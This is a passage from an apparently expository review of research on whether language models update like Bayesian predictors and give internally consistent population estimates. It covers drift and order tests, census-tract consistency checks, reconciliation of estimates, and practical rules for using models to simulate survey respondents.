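The researchers told the model that the observations were independent and came from the same source, gave it between 20 and 100 of them, and had it continue the list. For the coins and the bell curve, each test used 200 continuations. One statistic compared the first and second halves of each continuation, which should agree on average if there is no drift. Another measured the correlation between successive values. The researchers also generated continuations of the same length with an exact Bayesian predictor to see how much these statistics would vary by chance.

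Most models passed the coin test on short runs, in which they generated half as many flips as they had seen. GPT-4 was the main exception. Failures became more common on runs twice as long as the data. A further test with runs ten times as long kept only Llama 2 and Mistral, and both drifted steadily towards 1.

The long runs are harder to interpret because, as the researchers point out, a small chance of a slip at each step adds up. If a model had a 1% chance of going wrong at each flip, it would do so in 22% of runs of 25 flips and in 63% of runs of 100. A model could therefore fail the long test because of occasional slips, even if it handles the data well the rest of the time. The researchers removed outlying runs to limit this effect. A social scientist who generates a thousand respondents in a single conversation will still be affected by the drift, whatever its cause.

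The models did worse with the bell curve. With a mean of −1 and 100 observations, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed even on short runs, although the models often passed when the mean was 0. GPT-3.5 didn't drift, but its numbers had a variance of 0.71, so they couldn't have come from a Bayesian who believed the prompt. The prompt gave the variance as 1, and a Bayesian who was unsure of the mean would generate numbers with a variance above 1, because uncertainty about the mean adds to the spread.

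In the patient records, both models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, deviated from the Bayesian reference.

The last test measured how fast uncertainty shrinks. A Bayesian's interval for a share gets about half as wide each time the data quadruple. The researchers estimated the width from short generated runs of fair-coin flips, where the models mostly avoided drift. The width shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident after seeing few flips. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the right rate. Multiplying by a constant can't correct an interval that starts too narrow and then shrinks too slowly.

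The researchers concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They are right if the hypothesis is that it is exactly or nearly Bayesian in every setting they tried. Their coin results are more consistent with in-context learning being approximately Bayesian, at least for short runs. They also trained the smaller GPT-3 on 10,000 sequences of coin flips, and it drifted less, though it didn't pass every check. This improvement is expected under the log-loss argument, since the training data now resembled the test.

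### Madden's account of the experiments

Madden relies heavily on these experiments and is right on the main point, that a model generating one simulated respondent after another can change its own predictions without learning anything. Madden's advice to generate each respondent in a fresh conversation is also sound, because it prevents earlier synthetic answers from influencing later ones.

Madden's retelling states some details more strongly than the original. Madden reports "a consistent, non-zero drift" for GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, especially on longer sequences. But Llama 2 and Mistral mostly passed the short coin test, so whether they passed depended on the length of the run. Madden also treats exchangeability and the martingale property as the same condition. Every exchangeable predictor has the martingale property, but a predictor with the martingale property can still be very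 sensitive to order.

The claim about instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow instructions, needs the most correction. Madden says the experiments provide "strong empirical evidence" that tuned models are less coherent, but Falck and colleagues are more cautious. They observe that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only two tuned models in the study, generally did worst, and say this seems to suggest that tuning may have made matters worse. The most informative comparison is between GPT-3.5 and the larger GPT-3, which are similar apart from the tuning. GPT-3 did better on coins, but GPT-3.5 was the only model that passed the drift test on the bell curve with a mean of −1. These mixed results from two tuned models are a reason to test the same model before and after tuning.

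### Right updates from the wrong prior

Defenders of the Bayesian view can answer that drift over long runs matters less than whether a model updates sensibly on the data it is given. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested such updating in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They used coin flips and openly available models, and read the probability of heads directly from the network.

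Before seeing any flips, every model gave heads a higher probability than tails. Stating the coin's bias in the prompt ("When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time") hardly helped. Models without instruction tuning still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% whatever the stated bias, while the tuned ones did somewhat better. Showing the models example flips helped much more. Three flips clearly reduced the error, although even a hundred didn't eliminate it. Larger models, up to 12 billion parameters, were no better at this than small ones. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the updates are broadly Bayesian and that most of the error comes from bad priors.

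Their own measurements complicate this conclusion. Over 100 flips, ordinary Bayesian updating matched the general shape of the models' predictions but not closely, and a version that gradually forgets earlier flips fit much better. This version keeps a running total α for heads and β for tails. After each flip, it multiplies both totals by a discount γ, then adds 1 to the total for the side that came up. The predicted probability of heads is α / (α + β). This is exact Bayesian updating when γ = 1, and recent flips count for more when γ is below 1.

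The table shows the best-fitting discounts for three models, each with and without instruction tuning. The forecasts are calculated from those discounts, assuming a uniform prior and observations of seven yeses and three noes. A Bayesian would forecast 67% in every case.

| Model | Discount γ | Forecast if the yeses come first | Forecast if the yeses come last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 55% | 79% |
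| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 0.47 | 10% | over 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 31% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 0.91 | 59% | 76% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 12% | 99% |
| Gemma 2 2B, tuned | 0.31 | 3% | over 99% |

These effects are large. A discount of 0.47 amounts to remembering about two flips, which the prior can hardly explain. Some forgetting is partly justified here, because the coin in this experiment changed halfway from 75% heads to 25%, and forgetting is sensible if a coin might change. That justification doesn't carry over to survey respondents. In the table, instruction tuning was also associated with more forgetting in Llama and Gemma but less in Mistral.

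The forgetting predictor has the martingale property for any γ. Write S for α + β and p for the current forecast α/S. After one more answer, the average forecast is

(γα + p) / (γS + 1) = p × (γS + 1) / (γS + 1) = p

So it would pass the drift test perfectly, while giving 55% or 79% for the same ten answers, depending on their order.

Its martingale posterior would also be useless. Because the weight of a new answer never falls towards zero, a long enough run always ends in all yeses or all noes. A researcher who took those runs as beliefs about the population would conclude that everyone in it gives the same answer, and be unsure only whether that answer is yes or no. A drift test therefore needs an order test alongside it.

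### What order sensitivity costs

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that order effects rule out an exact posterior. They argue that it is more useful to ask how much order effects worsen a model's predictions, which they measure in log loss, the penalty used in training.

Let b be the Bayesian forecast, q the model's forecast for one particular order of the data, and q̄ the average of its forecasts over all the orders. The model's excess loss then splits into two parts:

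average of KL(b ‖ q) over orders = KL(b ‖ q̄) + J

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first part is the error that remains after averaging. The second part, J, is never negative and is the extra error from using a single order instead of the average.

In the table, the Bayesian forecast for untuned Llama 3.1 is 67%, while the two orders give 55% and 79%. Compared with the Bayesian forecast, using a single order adds an average of 0.05 bits of log loss per prediction (measured with base-2 logarithms). The mean of the two forecasts is also 67%, so averaging them removes almost all of the extra loss.

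The example also shows that a large swing in the estimated share can come with only a small increase in log loss. Even the exact Bayesian forecast has an expected loss of 0.92 bits here, because individual answers are unpredictable, and an increase of just 0.05 bits accompanies a 24-point swing.

Chlon and colleagues gave two Qwen2.5 models sequences of 256 zeros and ones. The excess loss was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 for the 14-billion-parameter model. Their forecasts were off by an average of about four and three percentage points, respectively. The standard error of a survey of 256 people is at most about three points. So the forecasts predict the next answer very well, but their errors are as large as the sampling error that an interval for the population should reflect.

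Averaging over orders cut the mismatch to roughly a tenth, which is the best support for the claim in the paper's title. When the order of the examples in a prompt carries no information, users can easily apply the same remedy by shuffling the examples several times and averaging the forecasts. On a general knowledge test, averaging 16 orders improved log loss by a tiny but reliable amount and left accuracy practically unchanged.

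The models also seem to do more than copy the observed frequency. After four binary observations, their forecasts, averaged over different orderings of the data, were closer to a Bayesian prediction than to the observed frequency. With 256 observations, the Bayesian prediction and the observed frequency are almost the same, so a Bayesian predictor can be distinguished from one that only counts only in tests with little data.

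The order effects appear to come from the positional encoding, which marks each token's position. Small transformers trained without it showed no order effects. In the smaller Qwen model, restarting the position numbers with each example cut the variation between orders by a factor of 21 but made predictions slightly worse. Language models need these encodings, unlike Müller and colleagues' networks.

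This defence covers predictions of the next answer from real data, but not predictions a model makes from its own earlier answers, which is where the drift appeared.

### Later tests of drift

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the drift test, earlier run on coin flips, to multiple-choice questions. They had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answer the same question repeatedly in a single conversation, and recorded the probability of each option at every step. In the example they show in detail, the probabilities drifted for about the first five answers, then settled. Starting the sequence with five answers the model had given in separate conversations removed most of the drift, as did extra training that penalised it.

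Kim and colleagues interpret the settled probabilities as the model's stable belief. If so, it was often a worse belief than the first one. On a common-sense test, Llama's most probable option after settling was correct on 50% of questions, compared with 78% when the model answered once. With the five starting answers, accuracy returned to 78% and the drift fell, but the calibration error rose from 0.13 to 0.20. On two other tests, calibration improved. They stress that removing drift doesn't guarantee calibration.

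Drift can also occur while a model reasons. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, think aloud about forecasting questions, contested opinions and whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. Another model rated how strongly the text at each step favoured a "yes". A Bayesian can't predict the direction of its next change of mind, so the researchers fitted

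change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × starting belief

and took β₁ as the score, which should be zero. It was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, topic and instructions. For contested opinions it averaged about 0.10 per step of reasoning. At that rate, a belief that starts at 80% gains five points per step on one that starts at 30%, so the models tended to talk themselves further into whatever they had leaned towards. Instructions to think critically made little difference overall.

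A positive score can come from good reasoning if the initial forecasts were too cautious. If a forecaster gives 70% to things that happen 90% of the time, good arguments should tend to push those forecasts up. But on the forecasting questions, combinations with scores further from zero also had less accurate final forecasts, which suggests that the reasoning was flawed.

There seems to be no published test of drift or order on the leading models of 2026. Kim and colleagues tested small models, and the older results don't establish how much larger and newer models drift. Potash's study included GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but it tested whether a model's probabilities combine correctly, and a model can pass that test and still drift.

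### Poker hands and surgeons

Coin flips are unusually easy evidence, since a model can do well by keeping a rough count. With other evidence, the model must judge how probable that evidence would be under each hypothesis. Ilanyan and Jain tested this with two-player poker in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*. They asked Llama 3.1 70B what kind of hand the opponent held, and compared 1,084 of its answers with exact calculations.

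The model gave weak "trash" hands a probability of 17%, when the correct figure was 66%. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect, a failure to account for how common something is to begin with. The model's updates were three to six times too large, and their correlation with the correct updates was about 0.06, so its estimates changed a lot, but hardly in response to what the opponent's bets revealed. Unlike with coins, the bad prior can't explain all of the error here. The result resembles that of Qiu and colleagues, whose untrained models learned little from users' choices of flights.

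Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, report better updating in GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models considered a man and a woman who work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. They estimated the chance that the man was the doctor, then estimated it again after learning that one of the two had recently performed surgery. They also estimated how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, and the researchers applied Bayes' rule to the models' own numbers to calculate what the second estimates should be. The models' second estimates came close to the calculated ones.

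However, the test was easy. In at least 99% of trials, the models put the share of nurses who perform surgery at exactly zero. Bayes' rule then gives a 100% probability that the person who performed the surgery is the doctor, for any prior between 0 and 1, so a model could answer correctly without weighing the prior against the evidence.

The "hypocrisy" in the title refers to a later task. After making similar estimates about a pilot and a flight attendant, the models rated a person who had said that a man who performed surgery was more likely to be a doctor than a woman who did. On scales from 1 to 7 for intelligence, accuracy, fairness and justice, GPT-4o's median rating was 2 and Claude's was 1, while human participants had given medians of 3 to 4. Vitali and Banaji see a contradiction, since the models had themselves used base rates for men and women. But if nurses never perform surgery,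 the man and the woman are both certainly doctors and the person is wrong, so at least the low accuracy ratings follow from the models' own numbers.

Their finding that question order changes the estimates is harder to explain away. When Claude had to start by estimating how many doctors and nurses perform surgery, all 210 of its final estimates were 100%. When that question came last, the median was 95%. GPT-4o showed a similar effect, and people a smaller one. The facts of the case were the same in both orders, so a Bayesian would have given the same answer. Claude's 95% depended partly on which questions it had already answered, so anyone who reports such a figure should also report the whole conversation that led to it.

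## Tests of whether estimates for subgroups add up to the whole

The drift and order tests need data in the prompt, but most people who ask a model about a population supply none. They might ask, for example, what share of adults smoke, and the model answers from what it learned in training. Researchers can still check whether such answers are consistent with one another, even when nobody knows the true figures.

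Suppose a model estimates that 40% of a population supports a policy. In separate conversations about the younger and older halves of that population, it answers 30% and 60%. Those two answers imply that the share of the whole population is

0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.45

so at least one of the three answers is wrong. The rule behind this is the law of total probability. For any division of a population into groups that don't overlap and leave nobody out,

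P(yes) = Σ_g P(g) × P(yes | g)

where P(g) is group g's share of the population. Somebody who answers all three questions from one posterior will always satisfy it.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models break rules of this kind. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of future events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England, and combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, such as P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B). The sums deviated from zero in all four models, in much the same pattern as people's do, and the deviations were smaller in larger models.

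They suggest the cause may be shrinkage, which pulls each answer towards 0.50. Suppose a model's underlying probabilities are coherent, with 0.30 and 0.20 for the parts and 0.50 for the whole, but each answer moves a fifth of the way towards 0.50. The answers become 0.34, 0.26 and 0.50, so the parts now add up to 0.10 more than the whole. Each adjustment is reasonable for an uncertain judge, but both parts move up while the whole stays the same.

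### Trees of subpopulations

*Partition, Prompt, Aggregate* (Wolf, Kleine Buening and colleagues, 2026) applied the law to trees of subpopulations. Such a tree might split adults into men and women, then split each group in two by age and again by education, giving eight groups at the bottom. The researchers described the subgroups to a model in words, collected its estimates, and combined them into an estimate for the whole population, with a weight for each group. A consistent model would produce the same population estimate from every level of the tree. The frontier models they tested widely failed to do this across several kinds of problem.

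With persona prompts, which describe a type of person for the model to answer as, they found a pattern they call the macro fallacy, in which combining estimates for finer subgroups often matches human data better than the model's direct estimate for the population. The pattern held across different subgroup trees and tasks. They infer that models contain relevant information about subgroups but don't reliably use it in their overall estimates.

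The source of the weights is another possible explanation. In the earlier example of a country where a minority writes most of the posts about a policy, a perfect predictor of posts gives a 62% chance that an unknown author supports it. The predictor's figures for the two groups combine to the same 62% if they are weighted by each group's share of posts, so its three probabilities are consistent. Census weights combine the group figures to the true 38% instead. The 24-point difference looks like the macro fallacy, but the improvement comes entirely from the census.

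A mismatch between a model's weighted subgroup estimates and its estimate for the whole population shows that the estimates are inconsistent only if the subgroup weights came from the model or the prompt. A social scientist who just wants the better estimate can ignore where the weights came from, but it matters more to someone who wants to know whether the model has a posterior over the population.

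### Census tracts in Cook County

Population counts avoid the problem of weights, because the populations of a place's parts add up to the population of the whole. The US census divides counties into tracts and tracts into block groups. Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026), in *Same Place, Different Answer*, asked models for the populations of 30 tracts in Cook County, Illinois, and of the 89 block groups inside them. Each question was in a separate conversation and gave the area's type, census code, location and land area. The researchers averaged the answers over three runs. The sum of a tract's block group estimates differed from the model's estimate for the tract by a median of 12.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 12.6% for Grok 4.7.

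Some of that gap is noise. Two answers about the same area typically differed by 12 to 14%, and noisy answers won't add up even if the estimates behind them do. To measure the effect of noise, the researchers adjusted each model's average answers until they added up exactly, added back the variation between runs, and measured the gap again. Over 1,000 such simulations, noise alone produced a median gap of 4.8 to 6.4%, depending on the model and the assumptions about the noise. No simulation produced a gap as large as those observed. Seven other combinations of model and reasoning effort also had larger gaps than noise alone would produce. With more reasoning, GPT-6.1 Sol's answers varied less between runs but came no closer to adding up.

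The mismatch can affect conclusions as well as totals. The researchers also asked the models for household incomes and listed the ten poorest tracts, first from a model's tract answers and then from its block-group answers. For both main models, the two lists differed by one tract. With census figures, both lists contained the same ten tracts.

In a second study, Shah and colleagues fixed their predictions in advance and tested three GPT models on 300 tracts and 964 block groups. The median gap between the block groups' total population and the model's answer for the tract was 16 to 29%, more than twice what noise would plausibly produce. Whether the total was above or below the model's answer depended on how many block groups the tract had. The table shows the median difference.

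| Block groups in the tract | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the same area) | −17% | −27% | −29% |
| 2 | −2% | −12% | −7% |
| 3 | +9% | +1% | +10% |
| 4 | +21% | +11% | +8% |
| 5 | +29% | +16% | +30% |
| 6 or 7 | +37% | +24% | +44% |

The strangest result is in the top row, which covers tracts with only one block group. Such a tract has the same land and residents as its block group, yet the models' estimates were 17 to 29% lower when the question described the area as a block group rather than a tract.

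Shrinkage explains most of the pattern. A model that has little information about an area should give an estimate near the typical size for areas of that type. If it gives every block group in a tract a similar estimate, the sum of those estimates grows with the number of block groups, while its estimate for the tract stays the same.

Shah and colleagues checked this with ordinary regressions, which also estimated one area at a time. When a regression used only the typical size of each type of area, its block group estimates added up to 36% less than its tract estimate in tracts with two block groups, and 59% more in tracts with five. Regressions that also used land area, location or neighbourhood had median gaps of 12 to 17%. The best language models did about as well, at 12 to 13%.

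### When sound estimates fail to add up

Since competent regressions fail this test too, failing it doesn't prove that an estimator is unsound. Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya (2026), in *Hierarchical forecasting*, give the relevant theorem. Let b₁ to b_k be the populations of a tract's block groups, and let E(· | I) be the expected value given information I, which for a Bayesian is the posterior mean. Then

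E(b₁ + … + b_k | I) = E(b₁ | I) + … + E(b_k | I)

This holds for any information I, as long as every term uses the same I. If the estimates use different information, even the best possible ones need not add up.

In a hypothetical county, every tract has 4,000 residents. Half the tracts have two block groups of 2,000 people, and the other half have four of 1,000. An estimator is given these facts, but not which kind of tract a given block group belongs to. It correctly estimates 4,000 residents for any tract. Its best estimate for any block group is the average, 1,333, because the small ones are twice as common as the large ones. These estimates add up to 2,667 in a tract with two block groups and 5,333 in a tract with four. The total is therefore off by a third in every tract, even though each estimate is the best available.

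The Cook County prompts resemble this case. Each prompt for a block group included its land area and location, but not the number or size of neighbouring block groups.

The label also gives information about population, because the county has three times as many block groups as tracts, so the average block group has a third as many residents. An estimator that doesn't know that a particular tract has only one block group should give a lower figure when the question says "block group". GPT-6.1 Sol's median answer for these areas under that label was 1,228, close to the county's median for block groups (1,218) and well below the areas' real median of 1,526. The top row of the table shows that the models failed to recognise the same place under two descriptions, which is a gap in knowledge and not necessarily a fault in reasoning.

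Supplying the missing information should close the gap if its absence is the whole explanation. Stating the number of block groups narrowed the gap from 12.0% to 9.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 17.2% to 12.0% for GPT-6 Luna, but widened it from 15.3% to 19.8% for GPT-5.4. The test covered only 30 tracts, and the prompts still left out the sizes of the other block groups. A cleaner experiment would include the details of the tract and all its block groups in every prompt and ask for one figure per conversation.

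Whatever information a model has, areas with twice the estimate should have about twice the population if the estimates are well calibrated. In the second study, when GPT-6.1 Sol's estimate for one block group was twice its estimate for another, the real ratio was typically only about 1.5. For GPT-5.4 it was about 1.2. The models shrank their estimates towards the typical size, but not enough given how little information they had. However, a Bayesian with a poor prior could make the same calibration error.

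*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a stricter view of consistency tests. It argues that separate prompts produce separate estimators of quantities in one shared probability space, not separate probability spaces. This is true, so when estimates of Cook County's populations don't add up, some of them must be wrong. But uncertain estimates are usually somewhat wrong, and a test can show that a model contradicts itself only if it holds the information fixed across prompts. The census results rule out a single posterior behind all of a model's conversations, but the model could still compute a new one for each prompt.

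### The same records in every question

Potash held the information fixed, in a test designed with LawZero's Scientist AI in mind. In one item, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close. The prompt gives their track records and explains how accurate careful and careless sources are. Separate conversations, all with these same records, ask for the probability that the plant will close, the probability that one of the sources is careful, and the probability of closure in each case. The correct answers satisfy

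0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

A model can get every number wrong and still pass, provided that its own numbers combine in the same way.

The gap between the direct answer and the rebuilt one can come from wording, since a model may give slightly different figures for "How likely is it that" and "What is the probability that". To separate this noise from real inconsistency, Potash asked some items in three wordings and measured each gap in log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points.

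Suppose the gaps for one item are +0.2, 0 and −0.2. They average zero, so the model is unstable but not consistently off in either direction. If the gaps are +0.5, +0.3 and +0.1, the average is 0.3, and the model seems to contradict itself however the question is phrased. Some of that average may still be noise, because averaging three answers leaves a third of the variance. The correction is to subtract it:

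(persistent gap)² = (average gap)² − (variance between wordings) / 3

For the second item this gives 0.3² − 0.04/3 = 0.077, or a persistent gap of about 0.28. Potash averages both terms over all the items before taking the square root, because three answers provide little information about any one item.

The direct and rebuilt answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed by less than two percentage points on average, and their persistent gaps were 0.08 and zero. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had clear persistent gaps of 0.27 to 0.35. GLM 5.3 had the same average gap as Gemini, 0.26, but its estimated persistent gap was only 0.11, and the true value could be zero. Averaging several answers would therefore help much more with GLM than with Gemini. A fixed correction wouldn't help much with the three models that had clear persistent gaps, because the direction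 of their inconsistency varied from item to item.

Both experiments tested GPT-6.1 Sol. Its answers almost added up when every prompt contained the same records, but were off by 12% when the prompts contained different facts. This is what one would expect if differing information caused much of the gap in Cook County. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because Potash's items are invented puzzles that require no knowledge of real populations.

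Larger gaps went with larger errors in all seven models. Direct answers with a gap above 0.5 were two to five times as far from the truth as those with a gap of at most 0.1, although GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus had only a few large gaps. Some of this link is unavoidable, because two figures that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. A large gap is a useful warning, but it doesn't show which figure is more accurate. When the gap was large, the rebuilt figure was closer to the truth in 64% of Gemini's cases but only 28% of Haiku's.

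There was no general macro fallacy here either. For every model, the rebuilt figure was closer to the truth on fewer than half of all the items. A likely reason is that the models had to estimate weights as well as the parts, which isn't needed for block-group populations, and so had more chances to make errors.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) also held the information fixed. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, on 160 items with three possible labels each. Every question repeated the definitions and stated that exactly one label applied. When they asked about each label separately, Jev's probabilities for an item added up to 1.14 on average, instead of 1.

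Li and colleagues also asked whether each label applied and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should total 1, however little information is available. Jev's total was off by 0.064 on average, about five times what its random variation would cause. The total for Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available language model, was off by 0.122 when it wrote out its probabilities and by 0.293 when the researchers read them from its next-token probabilities. In 196 of 480 cases, those token probabilities favoured "no" for both a statement and its negation.

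### Reconciling the estimates

When estimates don't add up, simple arithmetic can make them consistent, which forecasters call reconciliation. One standard method removes the inconsistency with the smallest possible changes, measured by the sum of their squares. It changes the 40%, 30% and 60% in the opening example to 43.3%, 28.3% and 58.3%.

This lowers the total squared error of the three estimates whatever the true figures are, though any one estimate can get worse. If the true figures are 38% for the whole population and 25% and 51% for the halves, the error for the whole population grows from 2 points to 5.3, while the errors for the halves shrink from 5 to 3.3 and from 9 to 7.3.

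Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved a general version for probabilities. Under any scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative that scores better whatever happens. If a forecaster gives each of three labels a probability of 0.38, as Jev does on average, the squared errors sum to 0.673 whichever label is right, compared with 0.667 if each label gets one third. The guaranteed gain is small because the inconsistency is small. A forecaster who gives the first label a probability of 1 and the others zero is also coherent, but the squared errors sum to 2 if that label is wrong.

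Shah and colleagues replaced each tract estimate with the average of that estimate and the sum of its block group estimates, then scaled the block groups to add up to the new figure. In their first study, this lowered the median tract error in all nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, by 2.9 to 6.2 percentage points. GPT-6.1 Sol's median error fell from 15.0% to 11.0%. In the second study, they compared several methods on about 145 tracts. The table gives the factor by which a typical population estimate was too high or too low, so 1.20 means it was off by about a fifth.

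| Estimate for the tract | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, average of 3 | 1.20 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| Direct answer, average of 12 | 1.19 | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Tract and block groups in one prompt | 1.19 | 1.29 | 1.32 |
| Number of block groups × county average | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Average of direct answer and block-group total | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Block-group total | 1.14 | 1.20 | 1.23 |

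Asking about the tract twelve times barely helped, so averaging out noise can't fully explain the improvement from adding up the block groups. Some of it comes from knowing the number of block groups, which the tract prompt left out. For GPT-6 Luna and GPT-5.4, multiplying that number by an average size was more accurate than the direct answer. The block-group total was more accurate still, so the models' answers must also have contained some information about the individual areas. Nguyen and colleagues similarly point out that, in forecasting generally, studies that attribute better forecasts to the addition rule have usually also pooled information from different sources. The macro fallacy may have the same two causes.

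Asking for all the figures in one prompt made them add up, mostly because the models set a total for the tract and divided it among the block groups, often in proportion to land area. In the first study, the single prompt made the block-group figures less accurate for four of the five models tested with it. GPT-5.4's median error rose from 30% to 38%.

### Adding up without being right

Census Tract 6609, in the Chicago Lawn area, has 5,631 residents. GPT-6.1 Sol estimated 3,218 for the tract and a total of 3,354 for its three block groups. The two figures are only 4% apart, but both are about 40% too low. Averaging them gives 3,286, which is still about 40% too low. Grok 4.7 estimated 5,821 for the tract, within 4% of the actual population, but its block group estimates added up to only 4,446. Averaging those two figures would make its tract estimate less accurate, changing it to 5,134.

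On a larger scale, too, estimates can add up to the whole and still be inaccurate for individual subgroups. Multiplying each census tract's land area by the county's average population density gives tract populations that add up exactly to the county's population, but their median error is 62%.

A model can get the total right with wrong estimates for some groups. *Population Fidelity* (2026) includes an example with three groups of equal size, whose average attitudes on a scale from 0 to 10 are 4, 5 and 6. A model that gives all three groups the answers of the whole population gets the overall average of 5 right, and so does one that swaps the second group's answers with the third's. Both models pass the addition test, and only survey data on the separate groups would reveal their errors.

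## Using a language model as a conditional predictor of human responses

A model's estimates can be consistent with one another and still be wrong, so users have to compare them with human data in any case. In Madden's alternative, that comparison is the whole justification for using a model. Users judge a conditional predictor as they would a regression, by how far its predictions fall from real outcomes, whether or not it holds a posterior. The drawback is that users don't know how large the errors are until they measure them, and a measurement for one kind of question may not apply to another. Most of Madden's practical rules are meant to make that measurement trustworthy.

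### One survey question from start to finish

In *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, Gao, Han and Liang (2026) gave GPT-4 descriptions of people in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running US household survey. One of these persona prompts describes a married 37-year-old man in Tennessee with one child and a job in architecture or engineering. It ends with the question "do you own a house or apartment or do you rent?", and the model replies 1 for own, 5 for rent or 8 for neither. Suppose a housing charity wants to use the same method to estimate homeownership in Tennessee.

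The charity first has to define the population and the quantity, because otherwise the model's estimate has no single right answer to be compared with. "The homeownership rate" could mean the share of households that own their home or the share of adults who live in a home their household owns. If 65 of every 100 households own their home and have two adults each, while the other 35 rent and have one adult each, the first figure is 65% and the second is 79%.

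The next step, explicit conditioning, is to write down everything the prediction is conditional on: the population, question, date, prompt, model version and sampling settings. The model fills any gap from its training text, and the charity won't know how. The date is easy to get wrong. The sample prompt from Gao and colleagues places the man in 2020, although they used the survey's 2021 wave. The one-year difference hardly matters for a question about home ownership, but it could matter a lot for one about working from home. The model version should be recorded because developers replace their models, and nobody can repeat a study that names only "ChatGPT". The charity also needs a source for its personas. Drawing them from census records would give it Tennessee's real mix of ages, incomes and families.

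The right sampling temperature depends on whether the goal is to estimate a population share or to predict individual answers. Suppose half of Tennessee's adults belong to a group in which 80% own their homes and half to a group in which 40% do, and the model has learned both figures exactly. At temperature zero, the model always gives its most likely answer, so it answers "own" for everyone in the first group and "rent" for everyone in the second, and the charity gets 50% owners instead of 60%. Those answers are the best available guesses about individuals, with an error rate of 30%. To estimate the share, the charity should average the model's probabilities or sample at temperature 1.

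The charity then starts a new conversation for each persona to avoid drift. It also puts "rent" before "own" in half the prompts. Models can favour an option because of its position, and Madden points out that a fixed order can then make answers seem to agree. Varying the order averages out some of this effect and shows how large it is.

Before looking at any results, the charity names the survey it will compare them with, the measure of error and the largest error it will accept. Otherwise, it could easily keep adjusting the prompt until the error looks small. Suppose it tries 18 wordings that all have a true average error of 6 points, and chance moves each measured error by about 1.5 points. The best of the 18 will typically appear to have an error of only 3.3 points. So the charity should choose its wording on one set of questions and measure the error on another. I would also compare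 the model with a simple baseline, such as the last published rate, because a model that is no more accurate than that isn't worth using.

Madden also wants researchers to report error and spread for each important subgroup. Accuracy varies between groups, and simulated answers often vary less than real ones. When they do, Madden advises giving the simulated answers less weight. Each subgroup needs enough human respondents to reveal the model's errors. The survey's margin of error for people under 30 is about 14 points with 50 respondents in that group and about 5 points with 400, so the smaller sample could easily miss a 10-point error by the model.

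The last tests change the question, because good results on a familiar question may depend on its familiar wording. The charity could reword it, or ask about people who own a mobile home but rent the land under it. Madden also suggests publishing the cases in which the model failed. The final claim should then cover only the range tested. The charity might report that this model and prompt estimated the share of Tennessee households that owned their home in 2021 to within 4 points overall, and to within 9 points for the under-35s. That result would not justify using the method to estimate home ownership in 2027 or to explain why people buy homes.

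### How much the persona's wording matters

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compares different ways of writing a persona prompt, a choice the charity also has to make. It uses three formats: telling the model that it is a person with a given identity, asking it to think of such a person, and continuing an interview in which the person has already stated their gender and race. Each format signals identity in three ways: through a name such as "Ms. Hernandez", a phrase such as "a Hispanic woman", or labelled categories like those on a form. With two phrasings of each combination, there are 18 prompts per group.

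Five openly available models answered 100 questions from US opinion surveys as members of eight demographic groups. For two of the five, the distribution of answers was further from the human one than random answers were. Prompts written as interviews, and prompts that used names to indicate the group, gave closer matches and fewer stereotypes. The best model, OLMo 2 7B, had a tenth as many parameters as Llama 3.3 70B, one of the weaker ones. When the models wrote self-descriptions and short biographies, up to 10.5% of those for Hispanic personas were not in English, compared with at most 0.8% for other racial groups, although every prompt was in English.

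These are small or older models, so the error rates may not apply to current ones, but the spread between prompts is still a good reason to publish their exact wording. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that differences in how much people's answers vary may explain why personas help on some survey questions and not on others.

### Why matching averages is not enough

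The standard that Madden recommends is algorithmic fidelity, which Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced in *Out of One, Many* (2022), published in a journal the following year. A model has algorithmic fidelity to a group if, given a description of its members, it reproduces the relationships between their attitudes, characteristics and behaviour. Argyle and colleagues set four criteria:

- **Social science Turing test:** readers can't tell the generated answers from human ones.
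- **Backward continuity:** readers can infer from an answer what kind of person the prompt described.
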